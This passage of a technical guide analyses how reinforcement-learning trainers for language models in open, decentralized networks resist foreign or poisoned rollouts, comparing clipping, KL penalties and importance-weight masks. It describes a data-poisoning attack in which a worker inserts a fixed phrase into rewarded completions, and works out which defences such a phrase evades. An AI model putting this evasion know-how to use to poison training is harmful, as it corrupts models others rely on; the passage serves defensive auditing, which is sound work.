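Other tokens can also keep moving a clipped token's ratio. All tokens share the model's weights, so an update that makes one phrase more likely usually does the same for similar phrases. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that the rest of the batch can push a ratio further outside the clip range, for instance when different samples have similar gradients. A worker's foreign rollouts can therefore reinforce one another even after some of their tokens are clipped. Momentum adds to the effect, because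 common optimisers average recent gradients and keep applying old ones for a few steps.

*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports ratios from about 0.007 to 4.48 on a simulated four-legged robot, although ε = 0.1 should have kept them between 0.9 and 1.1. The ratios kept growing with more passes over each batch. A token whose probability rose by a factor of 4.48 in every batch would go from 0.001 to above 0.5 in 5 batches instead of 35. This is a worst case, since 4.48 was the largest ratio observed, and nearly all ratios stayed below 1.2 in the language model that Liu and Chen measured.

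Because INTELLECT-2's trainer used each rollout only once, clipping never responded to the policy change caused by training on that rollout. It could limit a foreign habit only if the habit also appeared in rollouts from earlier steps of the same round.

With one update per batch, even this restraint disappears. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model that had to combine given numbers into a target number, using only the model's own rollouts. GRPO trained stably with two updates per batch. With one, the reward improved at first, but then the policy drifted far from its starting point and the reward collapsed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics showed the same late decline.

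This conflicts with Xi and colleagues, who found that training was stable on fresh data and grew less stable as the data became staler. Run length may explain the difference, since the collapse with one update came late in 800-step runs. The models and tasks also differed. Whatever the explanation, with a recomputed anchor and one update per batch, only the learning rate and other general limits slow the rise in a foreign token's probability.

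Those general limits can be strong. Jaghouar and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and scaled down any batch gradient with a norm above 0.1. But scaling shrinks every token's contribution by the same factor, so a foreign token keeps its share of the update.

### What the ratio and the clip each contribute

In PPO, the importance ratio multiplies the gradient and determines when clipping sets it to zero. Two teams separated these effects by removing one at a time.

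Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems, with eight completions per problem. They varied the age of the data. In a mixed setting, rollouts were 8 to 23 training steps old, and in the hardest test all of them came from the model as it was before training. The ratio's denominator was the older version that had written the rollout. One variant kept the clip but set the multiplying factor to 1:

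weight = A if the clip would let the gradient through, otherwise 0

At ε = 0.2, this variant performed almost identically to the version with the ratio and to ordinary GRPO. REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient with neither ratio nor clip, collapsed. Yao and colleagues also tried a much wider clip range, from 0.4 to 3, in the variant without the multiplying factor, which then learned faster and stayed stable except in the test that used only rollouts from the initial model. Raising GRPO's learning rate did not produce the same improvement.

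Zhang and colleagues found much the same on their number task, with two updates per batch. Over 300 steps, removing the ratio as a multiplier made little difference to GRPO, while removing the clip made training unstable. When they removed both, using a slightly different objective, training collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps in each of two runs.

Their exception was Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. The full version reached a final reward of 0.74, compared with 0.71 without the multiplier and 0.73 without the clip. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to smaller updates, because dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages. Yao and colleagues' REINFORCE also skipped that division but still collapsed, so update size can't be the whole explanation. However, their REINFORCE had no multiplying ratio and trained on much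 older data. Whether a clip is needed probably depends on both the size of the updates and the age of the rollouts.

Liu and Chen asked which parts of the clip matter. Plain PPO keeps the gradient for high ratios with negative advantages and for low ratios with positive ones. Their method removes it in both cases, so only tokens with ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 contribute to the gradient. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with each rule and tested it on 100 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. The figures in the table are percentages, averaged over three competitions.

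| Rule | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 34.5 | 59.4 |
| Dual-clip PPO, limit of 3 for negative advantages | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| Limit of 1.2 for negative advantages | 37.7 | 67.2 |
| Lower limit of 0.8 for positive advantages | 32.6 | 61.9 |
| Both limits | 38.3 | 70.3 |

Liu and Chen's results suggest that the exact limit on high ratios with negative advantages matters, although they conclude that only having some limit is decisive. A limit of 3 left average accuracy unchanged, while a limit of 1.2 raised it by 3.2 points. With both limits in place, loosening the one for negative advantages from 1.2 to 1.3 reduced accuracy from 38.3 to 33.7. These comparisons used one random seed, and most other settings crashed before training ended, so the differences may partly reflect chance.

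INTELLECT-2's δ of 4 is looser than any of these limits. This is consistent with Jaghouar and colleagues' report of greater stability, because they were trying to stop rare, very large jumps in a 32-billion-parameter model, and a loose limit can do that without affecting ordinary accuracy.

Yao and colleagues had also tested a rule that keeps only ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, with worse results: the model improved quickly at first but tended to collapse later. The gradient is the same as in Liu and Chen's method except for the scaling of the advantage, and a likely reason for the different results is staleness. The rule also removes the gradients that would bring an out-of-range token back towards the anchor. This does little harm when 99.8% of ratios are below 1.2, but much more when the data is many steps old. An operator who wants to use such a rule against foreign text should test it at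 the delays that honest workers have.

### Why these results don't carry over to foreign text

Both teams that removed the multiplying ratio found it unnecessary, and removing it can save compute. Zhang and colleagues' method, which needs no ratio, took about 18% less training time than a trainer that recomputes the old probabilities. But all the rollouts in these experiments came from the policy itself or earlier versions of it. Yao and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave expert data from other sources to future work.

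Multiplying by the ratio changes little when nearly every ratio is close to 1, but it is the only protection against the foreign token with a ratio of 0.002. In Yao and colleagues' variant, a rewarded token with any ratio up to 1.2 passes the clip and gets a weight of 1. Removing the multiplier would therefore make a truthful denominator as permissive as a recomputed anchor for rewarded text, even though the average reward might not change in a test with the policy's own rollouts.

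Yao and colleagues' own theoretical example shows the danger. A policy chooses among three actions with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. Another policy supplies the data and chooses them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.58. Without a ratio, the push on each action is its frequency in the data times its reward above the average:

- second action: 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.58) = 0.132
- third action: 0.1 × (1 − 0.58) = 0.042

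The policy settles on the second-best action because the data contains so much of it. With the correct importance weights, a policy that starts with equal probabilities would push the third action twice as hard as the second. The same thing can happen in a network that trains on outside rollouts if one group of workers submits many answers in a correct but inferior style. The rewards are accurate and no token looks extreme, but the trainer's updates depend on how often the workers used that style as well as how good it is.

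Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization, Zhang and colleagues' replacement for the clip, discards a completion if its tokens' average log-probability under the current policy is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. This prevents the policy from assigning too much probability to text that is already likely. The method stayed stable with one update per batch, where GRPO collapsed. Because the gate removes only high-probability completions, a foreign completion that is improbable under the current policy passes with full weight.

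They also tried adding a lower gate, which discards completions whose typical token probability is below 0.6. The final reward was 0.71 with the gate and 0.72 without it. The gate was meant to improve stability but made no difference to it. Using only the trainer's own probabilities, it would also discard foreign completions that are improbable throughout, but it would miss a short insertion. If 990 tokens in a completion average 0.86 and ten inserted tokens each have a probability of 0.001, the typical probability is still 0.80.

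## Decide whether the KL penalty adds protection

Clipping only slows the rise in a foreign token's probability, because the old policy in the ratio is itself updated during training. The KL penalty measures change from a fixed reference policy, so it seems a natural defence against foreign text, which may teach the policy to write things the reference rarely would. How much the penalty helps depends on its coefficient, β, and on where the trainer applies it.

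The KL divergence from the reference is the average of log(π_current / π_ref) over text that the current policy generates. There are far too many possible texts to calculate this exactly, so trainers estimate it from the tokens in the batch.

### In the reward or in the loss

Early PPO training from human feedback subtracted the penalty from each token's reward:

reward − β · log(π_current / π_ref)

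The penalty is then a number that lowers the advantage, and the trainer does not differentiate it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the anchor policy's probability in this formula instead of the current policy's, so the penalty stays the same through all updates on a batch.

GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, as a separate term that the trainer does differentiate. Its estimate for one token, often called k3, is

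k3 = q − 1 − log q, where q = π_ref(token) / π_current(token)

The part −log q is the same log-ratio as before. The part q − 1 averages zero over the current policy's own samples, so it reduces noise without changing the average. To get the gradient, note that only π_current depends on the weights:

∇q = −q · ∇ log π and ∇(−log q) = ∇ log π

so ∇k3 = (1 − q) · ∇ log π

The penalty therefore pulls against the advantage with a weight of β(1 − q). When a token is more likely than it was under the reference, q is between 0 and 1, so the pull can never exceed β. In the reward form, the pull is β times the log-ratio, which has no such limit.

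This table follows a token that the reference gives a probability of 0.001, with β = 0.1.

| Current probability | q | Pull in the loss form | Pull in the reward form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.230 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.461 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.621 |

Both forms of the penalty start at zero, so neither restrains a foreign token in the first update of a run. In the loss form, the pull reaches half its maximum when the token's probability has doubled, and it increases little as the probability grows further.

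### The pull against the push

If a quarter of a group's completions contain an inserted phrase and earn a reward of 1, while the rest fail, each poisoned completion has an advantage of about 1.73, as in the earlier example with one correct completion in four. With β = 0.1, the loss form cancels less than 6% of the advantage's effect. The reward form cancels about 36% once the token has reached a probability of 0.5, if the trainer subtracts the penalty directly from the advantage.

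The push weakens as the honest completions improve. If three quarters of the group succeed, including the poisoned completions, the advantage is 0.58 and the same β cancels up to 17% of the push.

The honest completions also resist the phrase, because the penalty applies to their tokens too. A simple model of one position in the text shows the combined effect. The policy gives the inserted token probability p, and the reference gives it almost none. The poisoned quarter always contains the token, while the honest completions are fresh samples from the policy and all fail. The poisoned completions push the token's score up by

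0.25 · (1.73 − β) · (1 − p)

Over the policy's own samples, the average pull on a token's score is β times the difference between its current and reference probabilities. The honest completions therefore pull the score down by about

0.75 · β · p

Their negative advantages have no average effect on the token, because they contain it as often as the policy predicts. The two forces balance at p = 0.84 for β = 0.1 and at p = 0.98 for β = 0.01. Keeping the token's probability at 10% would require a β of about 1.3.

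A coefficient that large would reduce accuracy. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, using only the models' own rollouts. Higher values gave lower accuracy with both forms of the penalty.

The reward form can penalize a longer insertion more heavily. In Shah and colleagues' version, the trainer adds up the penalties of all tokens in a completion and applies the total to every token. Five inserted tokens, each 500 times likelier than under the reference, would add up to 3.1 at β = 0.1, which is more than the push of 1.73 before any baseline. But if the reference assigns high probability to the rest of the phrase once it has begun, the total is little more than the first token's 0.62, so a phrase of ordinary words would escape most of the penalty.

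### How the penalty interacts with the clip

The penalty's placement also determines whether it still affects a clipped token. In the reward form, the penalty is part of the advantage and passes through PPO's clipped expression, so if the clip removes the gradient of a token with positive advantage, it removes the penalty's pull as well. In GRPO's objective, the penalty is outside the clipped expression, so it keeps pulling after clipping. This provides a restoring force that the clip alone doesn't, though at β = 0.1 the force is still weaker than 0.1 per token.

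When all completions in a group get the same reward, a KL penalty in the loss is the only term that still contributes a gradient. On prompts that the model always solves, it could slowly undo a habit learned from foreign rollouts. A trainer that discards such groups, as INTELLECT-2's did, loses this effect.

### On foreign text, the estimate is no longer the KL divergence

If the trainer recomputes the current policy's probabilities, workers supply none of the numbers in the KL penalty. But they still choose which tokens the trainer averages over, and the estimate assumes that the current policy chose them. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) points out that, in reinforcement learning generally, this divergence is hard to estimate when another policy supplied the samples.

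Suppose the current policy opens half of its answers with a certain token, the reference does so one time in a thousand, and the two agree on the relative frequency of all other openings. Then k3 is 5.22 for that token and 0.31 for any other opening. Its average over the policy's own samples is 2.76, the true divergence at that position. The trainer would log 5.22 if every completion came from a worker who always used the token, and 0.31 if every completion came from a worker who never used it, although the policy is the same in all three cases. An operator who wants to know how far the model has drifted should therefore measure the divergence on fresh samples from the operator's own copy.

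The gradient can do more harm when the policy has moved away from a token. In that case q is above 1, and the penalty pushes the token's probability back up with no limit on its strength. If a token has a probability of 0.1 under the reference and 0.001 under the current policy, q is 100, and at β = 0.1 the upward weight is 9.9, whatever the completion's reward. The current policy would rarely write this token, which keeps its average contribution small, but a worker still running the original model would write it a hundred times as often. The KL term would then amplify this foreign text, pulling the policy back towards its old behaviour several times harder than a reward with an advantage of 1.73 would.

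*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, blames these unbounded weights for noisy updates and unstable training. The remedy it describes is to multiply k3 by the ratio of the current to the old policy's probability. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives what this does to the gradient. When the ratio is 1, the product rule gives

(k3 + 1 − q) · ∇ log π = log(π_current / π_ref) · ∇ log π

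which is the gradient of the reward form. At β = 0.1, the pull on the token that rose from 0.001 to 0.5 goes from 0.10 to 0.62, and the upward push on the abandoned token falls from 9.9 to 0.46. The correction therefore helps in both directions.

Weighting the KL penalty by the importance ratio corrects for the origin of the text only if the denominator is the true behaviour probability. With a recomputed anchor, the ratio is 1 at the first update even for a foreign token, so the weighting improves the form of the gradient but the average is still over foreign text. With the true probability from the worker, a ratio of 0.002 shrinks the penalty and the reward term by the same factor. Any protection then comes from the importance weighting, and the KL term adds little.

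In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that implementations of the loss form commonly omit this correction, whereas the reward form gets it from PPO's ratio. An auditor should check the code for it. Even when each token is corrected, an exact estimate for a whole completion requires the product of many token ratios, which varies greatly for long texts. Shah and colleagues conclude that none of the common combinations gives an unbiased gradient on off-policy data.

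The choice of estimator also matters, since two of the combinations they tested fail even without foreign text. Putting the plain log-ratio in the loss gives every token's gradient the same weight, β, and these gradients average to zero over the policy's own samples. The penalty therefore adds noise without restraining the policy, and it destabilised several runs. Putting k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. Because k3 is never negative, it penalises tokens that the policy writes less often than the reference does, as well as those it writes more often.

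### The direct test against inserted text

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested the KL penalty against deliberately foreign rollouts. Four nodes trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on grade-school mathematics and shared their completions. One node inserted a fixed phrase at the start of correct solutions, so three of the twelve completions for each prompt contained it. Without a KL term, nearly all the honest models' completions contained the phrase within about 40 iterations.

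They then repeated the run with β at 0.01 and at 0.1. The KL penalty gave what they call "minimal defense" and made learning worse when no attacker was present. This is expected from the calculation above, since the penalty's pull is small compared with the advantage at either setting.

The test was limited to one small model and one phrase, and its learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ was 67 times INTELLECT-2's. It made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Blagoev and colleagues' formula puts the penalty in the loss, so the result doesn't rule out that a penalty in the reward would protect better. A lower learning rate would give an operator more time to notice the phrase, but it scales the effects of the penalty and the reward equally, so it is unlikely to change which is stronger.

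### What the penalty is useful for

The strongest evidence for keeping a KL term comes from training on stale data. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles with rollouts that were up to 5, 10 or 20 steps behind the current policy. At β = 0.005, both the plain log-ratio in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilised training where it was unstable without a penalty. This weak penalty was enough for rollouts that all came from earlier versions of the same policy. It would barely affect the consistent push from a worker who repeatedly submits the same rewarded phrase.

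For this purpose, the reward form looks like the better choice. It outperformed GRPO's loss form on every evaluation task in the stale-data test on mathematics. It also did better when the models trained on fresh rollouts, where, at β = 0.05, the average relative gain for one 7-billion-parameter model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, also advises putting the penalty in the reward until libraries include the corrected loss. In verl, the relevant setting is `use_kl_in_reward`.

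Open networks have given the KL penalty a small weight or dropped it. INTELLECT-2 used a coefficient of 0.001. At that value, the penalty's pull on a token that has become likelier is at most 0.06% of a push of 1.73. Jaghouar and colleagues tried larger values because their models tended to collapse late in training. A stronger penalty delayed the collapse but also slowed learning, so they did not consider it an effective remedy. Prime Intellect seems to have since removed the penalty from prime-rl, according to Shah and colleagues. The squared penalty in that library's current default loss does not replace it, because it does not tie the model to a fixed reference.

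grail-v0 has no reference penalty either. Templar Research removed it because other studies had found that it adds little in training for reasoning and can hinder exploration. A small entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, took its place and gave the most stable training in runs with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The bonus mildly discourages any token from becoming near-certain, but it has no record of what the model used to write. *DeepSeek-V3.2* offers some support for the decision, since a weak penalty or none at all could improve results in mathematics.

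These teams were choosing a coefficient for learning and stability, and a small one or none is reasonable for those purposes. An auditor should expect almost no protection against foreign text from such a small KL penalty, and leaving it out of a network like these sacrifices very little protection.

Some trainers reduce the drawbacks of a stronger penalty by periodically resetting the reference to the current policy. Liu and colleagues cite one such method, ProRL, as evidence that the penalty helps in long runs. But a reset makes any foreign habit part of the reference. If the inserted token has reached a probability of 0.5 by then, the penalty on it drops to zero, and later the penalty works against unlearning the habit. An operator who uses resets should inspect fresh samples from the model before each one.

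## Choose a weight cap or a rejection mask

Unlike the KL penalty, the importance weight depends on which policy generated a rollout. Since 2025, developers have built several corrections that cap this weight or use it to decide which tokens or rollouts to remove from the loss. All of them need the behaviour policy's probability, which the worker supplies in an open network.

The developers meant these corrections for text that the right model generated on different software or with old weights. An operator therefore has to work out separately what each correction does to foreign text.

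### How far apart honest programs can be

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the gap in log-probability between vLLM and a trainer with the same weights. For one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model, the two programs gave most tokens nearly the same probability, but at one position they assigned the highest probability to different tokens. While a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained, the average gap stayed small, but the largest gaps in a batch came close to 1.0. A gap of 1.0 gives an importance weight of 2.7 or 0.37.

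The study introduced VeXact, a generator whose log-probabilities match the trainer's exactly, to test whether such gaps matter. With the plain policy gradient and a 30-billion-parameter model, the vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280, and its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached 0.534. With GRPO and the smaller model, the training reward stayed near 0.93 under VeXact. Under vLLM, it fell to almost zero with a recomputed anchor and to about 0.4 with the generator's log-probabilities in the denominator. Small numerical differences can therefore ruin a run with either denominator, even when none of the rollouts are foreign.

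Mixture-of-experts models produce the largest gaps because they send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and a rounding difference can change which ones. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.9 in the generator and 0.001 in the trainer. The paper puts the ratio at about 900, but it defines the ratio as trainer over generator, which gives 1/900, a log-ratio of −6.8. An honest worker can therefore upload a token that looks as foreign as one written by another model.

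The opposite error, a very high weight, does more damage to training. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that tokens with weights above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in importance weights for a trained mixture-of-experts model. This explains why many corrections limit only high weights. But text from another model mostly has weights below 1 if the worker reports its probabilities truthfully.

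### The formulas

In this table, w is a token's importance weight and T is the number of tokens in the rollout. The thresholds are the usual ones in Li's verl guides.

| Correction | Formula | Usual threshold | Effect on an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling per token (token TIS) | min(w, C) | C from 1.5 to 5 | Shrinks a high weight to C |
| Truncated importance sampling per sequence (Seq-TIS) | min(product of all w, C), applied to every token | C from 2 to 10 | Shrinks the whole rollout |
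| Masked importance sampling per sequence (Seq-MIS) | the product, or 0 if it is out of bounds | 0.5 to 2 | Drops the rollout |
| IcePop | w, or 0 if it is out of bounds | 0.5 to 5 | Drops the token |
| Geometric-mean rejection | (product of all w)^(1/T) | 0.999 to 1.001 | Drops the rollout |
| K2 rejection | ½ (log w)² | mean: 2 to 2.5; sum: 2.5 to 4; maximum: 2.5 | Drops the rollout |
| K3 rejection | mean of w − 1 − log w | 0.001 to 0.01 | Drops the rollout |

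K3 is the formula from GRPO's KL penalty with a different ratio. Both K2 and K3 are zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise, so deviations in opposite directions can't cancel as they can in the geometric mean. K2 treats weights of 10 and 1/10 alike. Li also lists a version of K2 that drops individual tokens, with a limit of 1.5 to 3.

A trainer can use the last three rules without weighting, but then a foreign token in an accepted rollout has the same weight as any other token. Adding token TIS gives each token its own weight, and verl has presets for some of these combinations.

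Two verl settings can undo the protection. Li explains that IcePop changes the weights, whereas the rejection rules change the mask. In bypass mode with the clipped loss, verl ignores separate weights, so IcePop would have no effect, but a rejection rule still would. verl also has an option, off by default, that rescales the weights in each batch to average 1. If a batch contains only foreign rollouts, each with a sequence weight of 0.05, rescaling restores each to a weight of 1.

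### Five unusual tokens in 500, then in 10,000

Suppose a rollout has 500 tokens. The anchor and behaviour policies assign the same probability to 495 of them, so those tokens have a log-ratio of 0. The other five form a phrase with a log-ratio of −7 per token, so each has a weight of 0.0009. This would happen if another model wrote the phrase and gave each token a probability of 0.9, while the anchor gave each one 0.0008. The last column shows the results for the same phrase in a rollout of 10,000 tokens.

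| Correction | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token TIS, cap 2 | Five tokens at 0.0009, the rest at 1 | The same |
| Seq-TIS, cap 2 | Every token near 0 | The same |
| Seq-MIS, bounds 0.5 and 2 | Drops the rollout | The same |
| IcePop, bounds 0.5 and 5 | Drops five tokens, keeps the rest at 1 | The same |
| Geometric mean, bounds 0.999 and 1.001 | 0.932: drops the rollout | 0.9965: drops the rollout |
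| Mean K2, limit 2 | 0.245: keeps the rollout | 0.012: keeps the rollout |
| Sum of K2, limit 4 | 122.5: drops the rollout | 122.5: drops the rollout |
| Maximum K2, limit 2.5 | 24.5: drops the rollout | 24.5: drops the rollout |
| Mean K3, limit 0.01 | 0.060: drops the rollout | 0.0030: keeps the rollout |

Token TIS nearly removes the phrase because it multiplies by the importance weights, which are 0.0009 here. The PPO ratio gave the same protection when its denominator was correct. The cap of 2 has no effect on these weights because it changes only those above 2. An upper cap alone never rejects a token whose ratio is close to zero.

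Under Seq-TIS, the product of the weights is e⁻³⁵, which verl raises to e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths, to avoid numerical errors. The whole rollout then has almost no influence, even without being rejected. Seq-MIS with only an upper limit gives the same result.

The averages fall by a factor of twenty when the rollout is twenty times as long. The mean K3 limit rejects the short rollout but accepts the long one, unless the operator sets it near the strict end of the usual range. The geometric mean's bounds are narrow enough to reject the rollout at 10,000 tokens, and would accept it only beyond about 35,000. But a small error in the other direction can offset the phrase's effect on the geometric mean. If rounding in the reported numbers raised the log-ratio of the other tokens by 0.003 on average, the geometric mean would be about 0.9995 and the rollout would pass.

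Mean K2 misses the phrase in both rollouts because a limit of 2 corresponds to weights that are off by a factor of about seven on every token. To reach that limit, the phrase would need 41 tokens in the short rollout or 817 in the long one. This limit could catch gibberish or a badly broken generator, but it is far too loose to catch an inserted phrase.

The maximum doesn't depend on length. A limit of 2.5 on K2 allows weights from about 0.11 to 9.4. Honest tokens with a log-ratio of 1.0, the largest gap in the VeXact experiments, have a K2 of 0.5 and pass. The mixture-of-experts token with a log-ratio of −6.8 has a K2 of 23, which exceeds the limit.

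All these results assume that the reported probabilities come from whatever wrote the phrase. If someone types five tokens into the right model's answer and reports that model's probabilities for them, every weight is 1 and no rule in the table is triggered.

### The bias against long answers

A product of many weights can be far from 1 even when each weight is close to it. Li calls this the length trap. If the average weight is 1.1, the product is 2.6 for a completion of 10 tokens and almost 14,000 for one of 100 tokens. A mask on the product would keep the first and reject the second, although the models differ equally per token on both. Training would then use mostly short answers, which is a serious problem for a model meant to reason at length.

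On honest rollouts the products usually shrink, unlike in Li's example, because the average log-ratio over the writer's own tokens is never positive. Suppose rounding gives each token's log-ratio a standard deviation of 0.03, independently of the others, and a mean of −0.00045, which keeps the average weight at 1. The typical product is then 0.80 for 500 tokens and 0.011 for 10,000, so Seq-TIS would reduce a typical 10,000-token answer to about 1% of its normal weight. This table gives the share of honest rollouts that three masks would keep, treating the sum of the log-ratios as normally distributed.

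| Mask | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Product between 0.5 and 2 | 67% | 6% |
| Geometric mean between 0.999 and 1.001 | 52% | 97% |
| Mean K3 at most 0.001 | nearly all | nearly all |

The geometric mean removes the bias against long answers but can introduce one against short answers, because their random errors average out over fewer tokens. The rule is length-invariant, as Li calls it, when every token has the same ratio, but not when the ratios vary at random. In this example, mean K3 is not biased against either length.

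A mask based on a per-rollout maximum is also biased against long rollouts. If one legitimate token in 20,000 exceeds the limit, the mask rejects about 2.5% of rollouts with 500 tokens and 39% of those with 10,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their method, which masks on a maximum, and offer variants that adjust for length.

### Whether to drop the token or the rollout

Token masks leave the rest of the rollout in the loss, including the text after an inserted phrase. Tokens in that text can have weights near 1 even though the policy would rarely have reached that point by itself. Yu and colleagues point out that token weights correct for the choice of the next token but not for the text before it.

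Li (who also wrote verl's guides) and colleagues conclude that the trainer should discard the whole rollout if the divergence at any token is too large. They start from a bound on how far the objective that the trainer optimises can differ from the true change in reward. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical bound is 1,677, which is useless when the reward can't exceed 1. With the same divergence and some further assumptions, their own bound is 4.1, which is much smaller but still above the maximum reward. All their bounds depend on the largest divergence at any position, and they prove that a small average divergence doesn't guarantee a small maximum.

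Li and colleagues' method, trust region masking, calculates the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position and rejects a rollout if the largest value exceeds a limit. They tested it on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model. A limit of 0.05 on the maximum kept training stable, and so did a limit of 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average failed when used separately but worked when used together. They advise checking that the mask accepts more than 70% of rollouts, and treat a lower rate as evidence that the two policies are too far apart for the bound to apply.

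This exact version suits an operator's own servers better than an open network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and two bytes per number, the generator's probabilities for 10,000 positions take up 2 gigabytes. The comparison also ignores which token actually follows, so it would miss a phrase someone typed into the right model's output. When the full probabilities aren't available, Li and colleagues recommend K2 for the maximum and K3 for the average.

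Experiments with stale data support the concern about the text after an outlier. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that widening the clip range to 0–5 restored strong early learning from very old rollouts, but that training could then collapse. It traced the collapse to tokens with low ratios and negative advantages, and found that the harmful updates came from the part of the completion after those tokens.

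However, accuracy tests with honest rollouts don't favour dropping whole rollouts. Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
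| Token TIS | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| Seq-TIS | 32.28 | 35.95 | 68.99 |
| Seq-MIS | 31.15 | 36.10 | 68.68 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

IcePop did better than Seq-MIS on all three models, though the gap was clear only on the first. An operator who drops whole rollouts should do it because they distrust the text, and shouldn't expect it to improve accuracy on honest data.

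The last row is Yu and colleagues' own method. It caps each token's weight at 1 + 2.3 · (1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability of the token. The cap is 1.115 for a token with p = 0.95 and rises to nearly 3.3 for rare tokens. This limits the damage when a worker reports too low a probability for an ordinary token. It gives no extra protection against the inserted phrase, whose weights are far below any cap.

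Two of their ablations on the first model performed badly. Raising low weights to at least (1 + p)/2 reduced average accuracy to 6.0%, compared with 28.9% before any training. That rule would also have restored the inserted phrase to half of its normal weight. Using an ordinary token cap of 1.13 instead of 2 reduced accuracy to 8.9%. An operator shouldn't tighten the cap to catch more foreign text, because that text's weights aren't near the cap.

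### The combination that came closest to zero mismatch

The study compared each remedy with a VeXact run, which had no mismatch. It tried sequence rejection alone and together with token TIS. The combination followed the VeXact run most closely, and it made little difference whether the rejection rule summed log-ratios or K3 values. The combination probably works best because token TIS handles isolated outliers, while rejection handles rollouts in which many small errors accumulate.

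The study also found that rejecting rollouts by their importance weight gave higher rewards than rejecting them by the ratio of the current policy to the behaviour policy, which mixes the mismatch with the trainer's own updates. The ordinary PPO ratio was a poor warning signal when the trainer recomputed the anchor, because estimates of KL divergence from that ratio stayed nearly flat for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

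The token cap in these runs was 2, and the rejection limit was 0.001. The study's formula sums K3 over the response, but 0.001 is verl's usual limit for the mean. A limit that low on the sum would reject almost any long response. Anyone who copies the setting should check whether the code uses the sum or the mean.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports other runs in which truncated and masked importance sampling only delayed the collapse. It proposes a schedule that lowers the learning rate, which limits the harm from every token, whatever its origin.

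### Old rollouts and rollouts from another model

M2PO (Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization) is a mask for stale data. It masks outliers to limit the second moment of the ratios, a kind of average in which the most extreme tokens count most. Zheng, Zhao and Chen, who introduced it in *Prosperity before Collapse* (2025), report that training on rollouts at least 256 updates old matched training on fresh ones. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) later found that its own method, MinPRO, beat M2PO by 1.4 points on strongly off-policy data with an 8-billion-parameter model.

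These results help honest workers with slow connections, since an operator need not reject a rollout merely because it is old. They provide little evidence about inserted text, because all the data came from earlier versions of the policy and a limit on an average still allows a few extreme tokens among many ordinary ones.

In the closest test of truly foreign text, *Jackpot*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a small model write the rollouts for a larger one to save compute. They note that the KL divergence between two different models is often ten times larger than that from staleness or reduced numerical precision. Token TIS did not keep training stable, even though they ran both models themselves and so had accurate probabilities.

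Jackpot drops tokens at random. It keeps each one with probability

min(1, w / λ)

where λ sets how strict the rule is, and then reweights the tokens that remain. At λ = 1, a token with a weight of 0.0009 survives about once in 1,100 tries, while a token that the trained model considers at least as likely as the small model does always survives. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a given share of accepted tokens, no other rule of this kind brings the accepted text closer to the trained model's distribution.

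When a 1.7-billion-parameter model generated rollouts to train a 4-billion-parameter model, the larger model reached 59.5% on math competition problems with Jackpot and 46.4% with token TIS. It reached 58.1% when trained on its own rollouts. Jackpot runs stayed stable for about 300 steps, but some diverged later.

An open network couldn't reproduce this result with the mask alone. Chen and colleagues also trained the small model to imitate the large one throughout, to keep the gap between them from widening, and an operator can't do that with a stranger's model. The token TIS runs included the same training and still fell behind. If a worker substitutes a smaller model, token weights will reduce the influence of its most unusual tokens, but Jackpot's results suggest that this isn't enough when such rollouts make up most of the data. Nobody tested a small share of such rollouts in these experiments.

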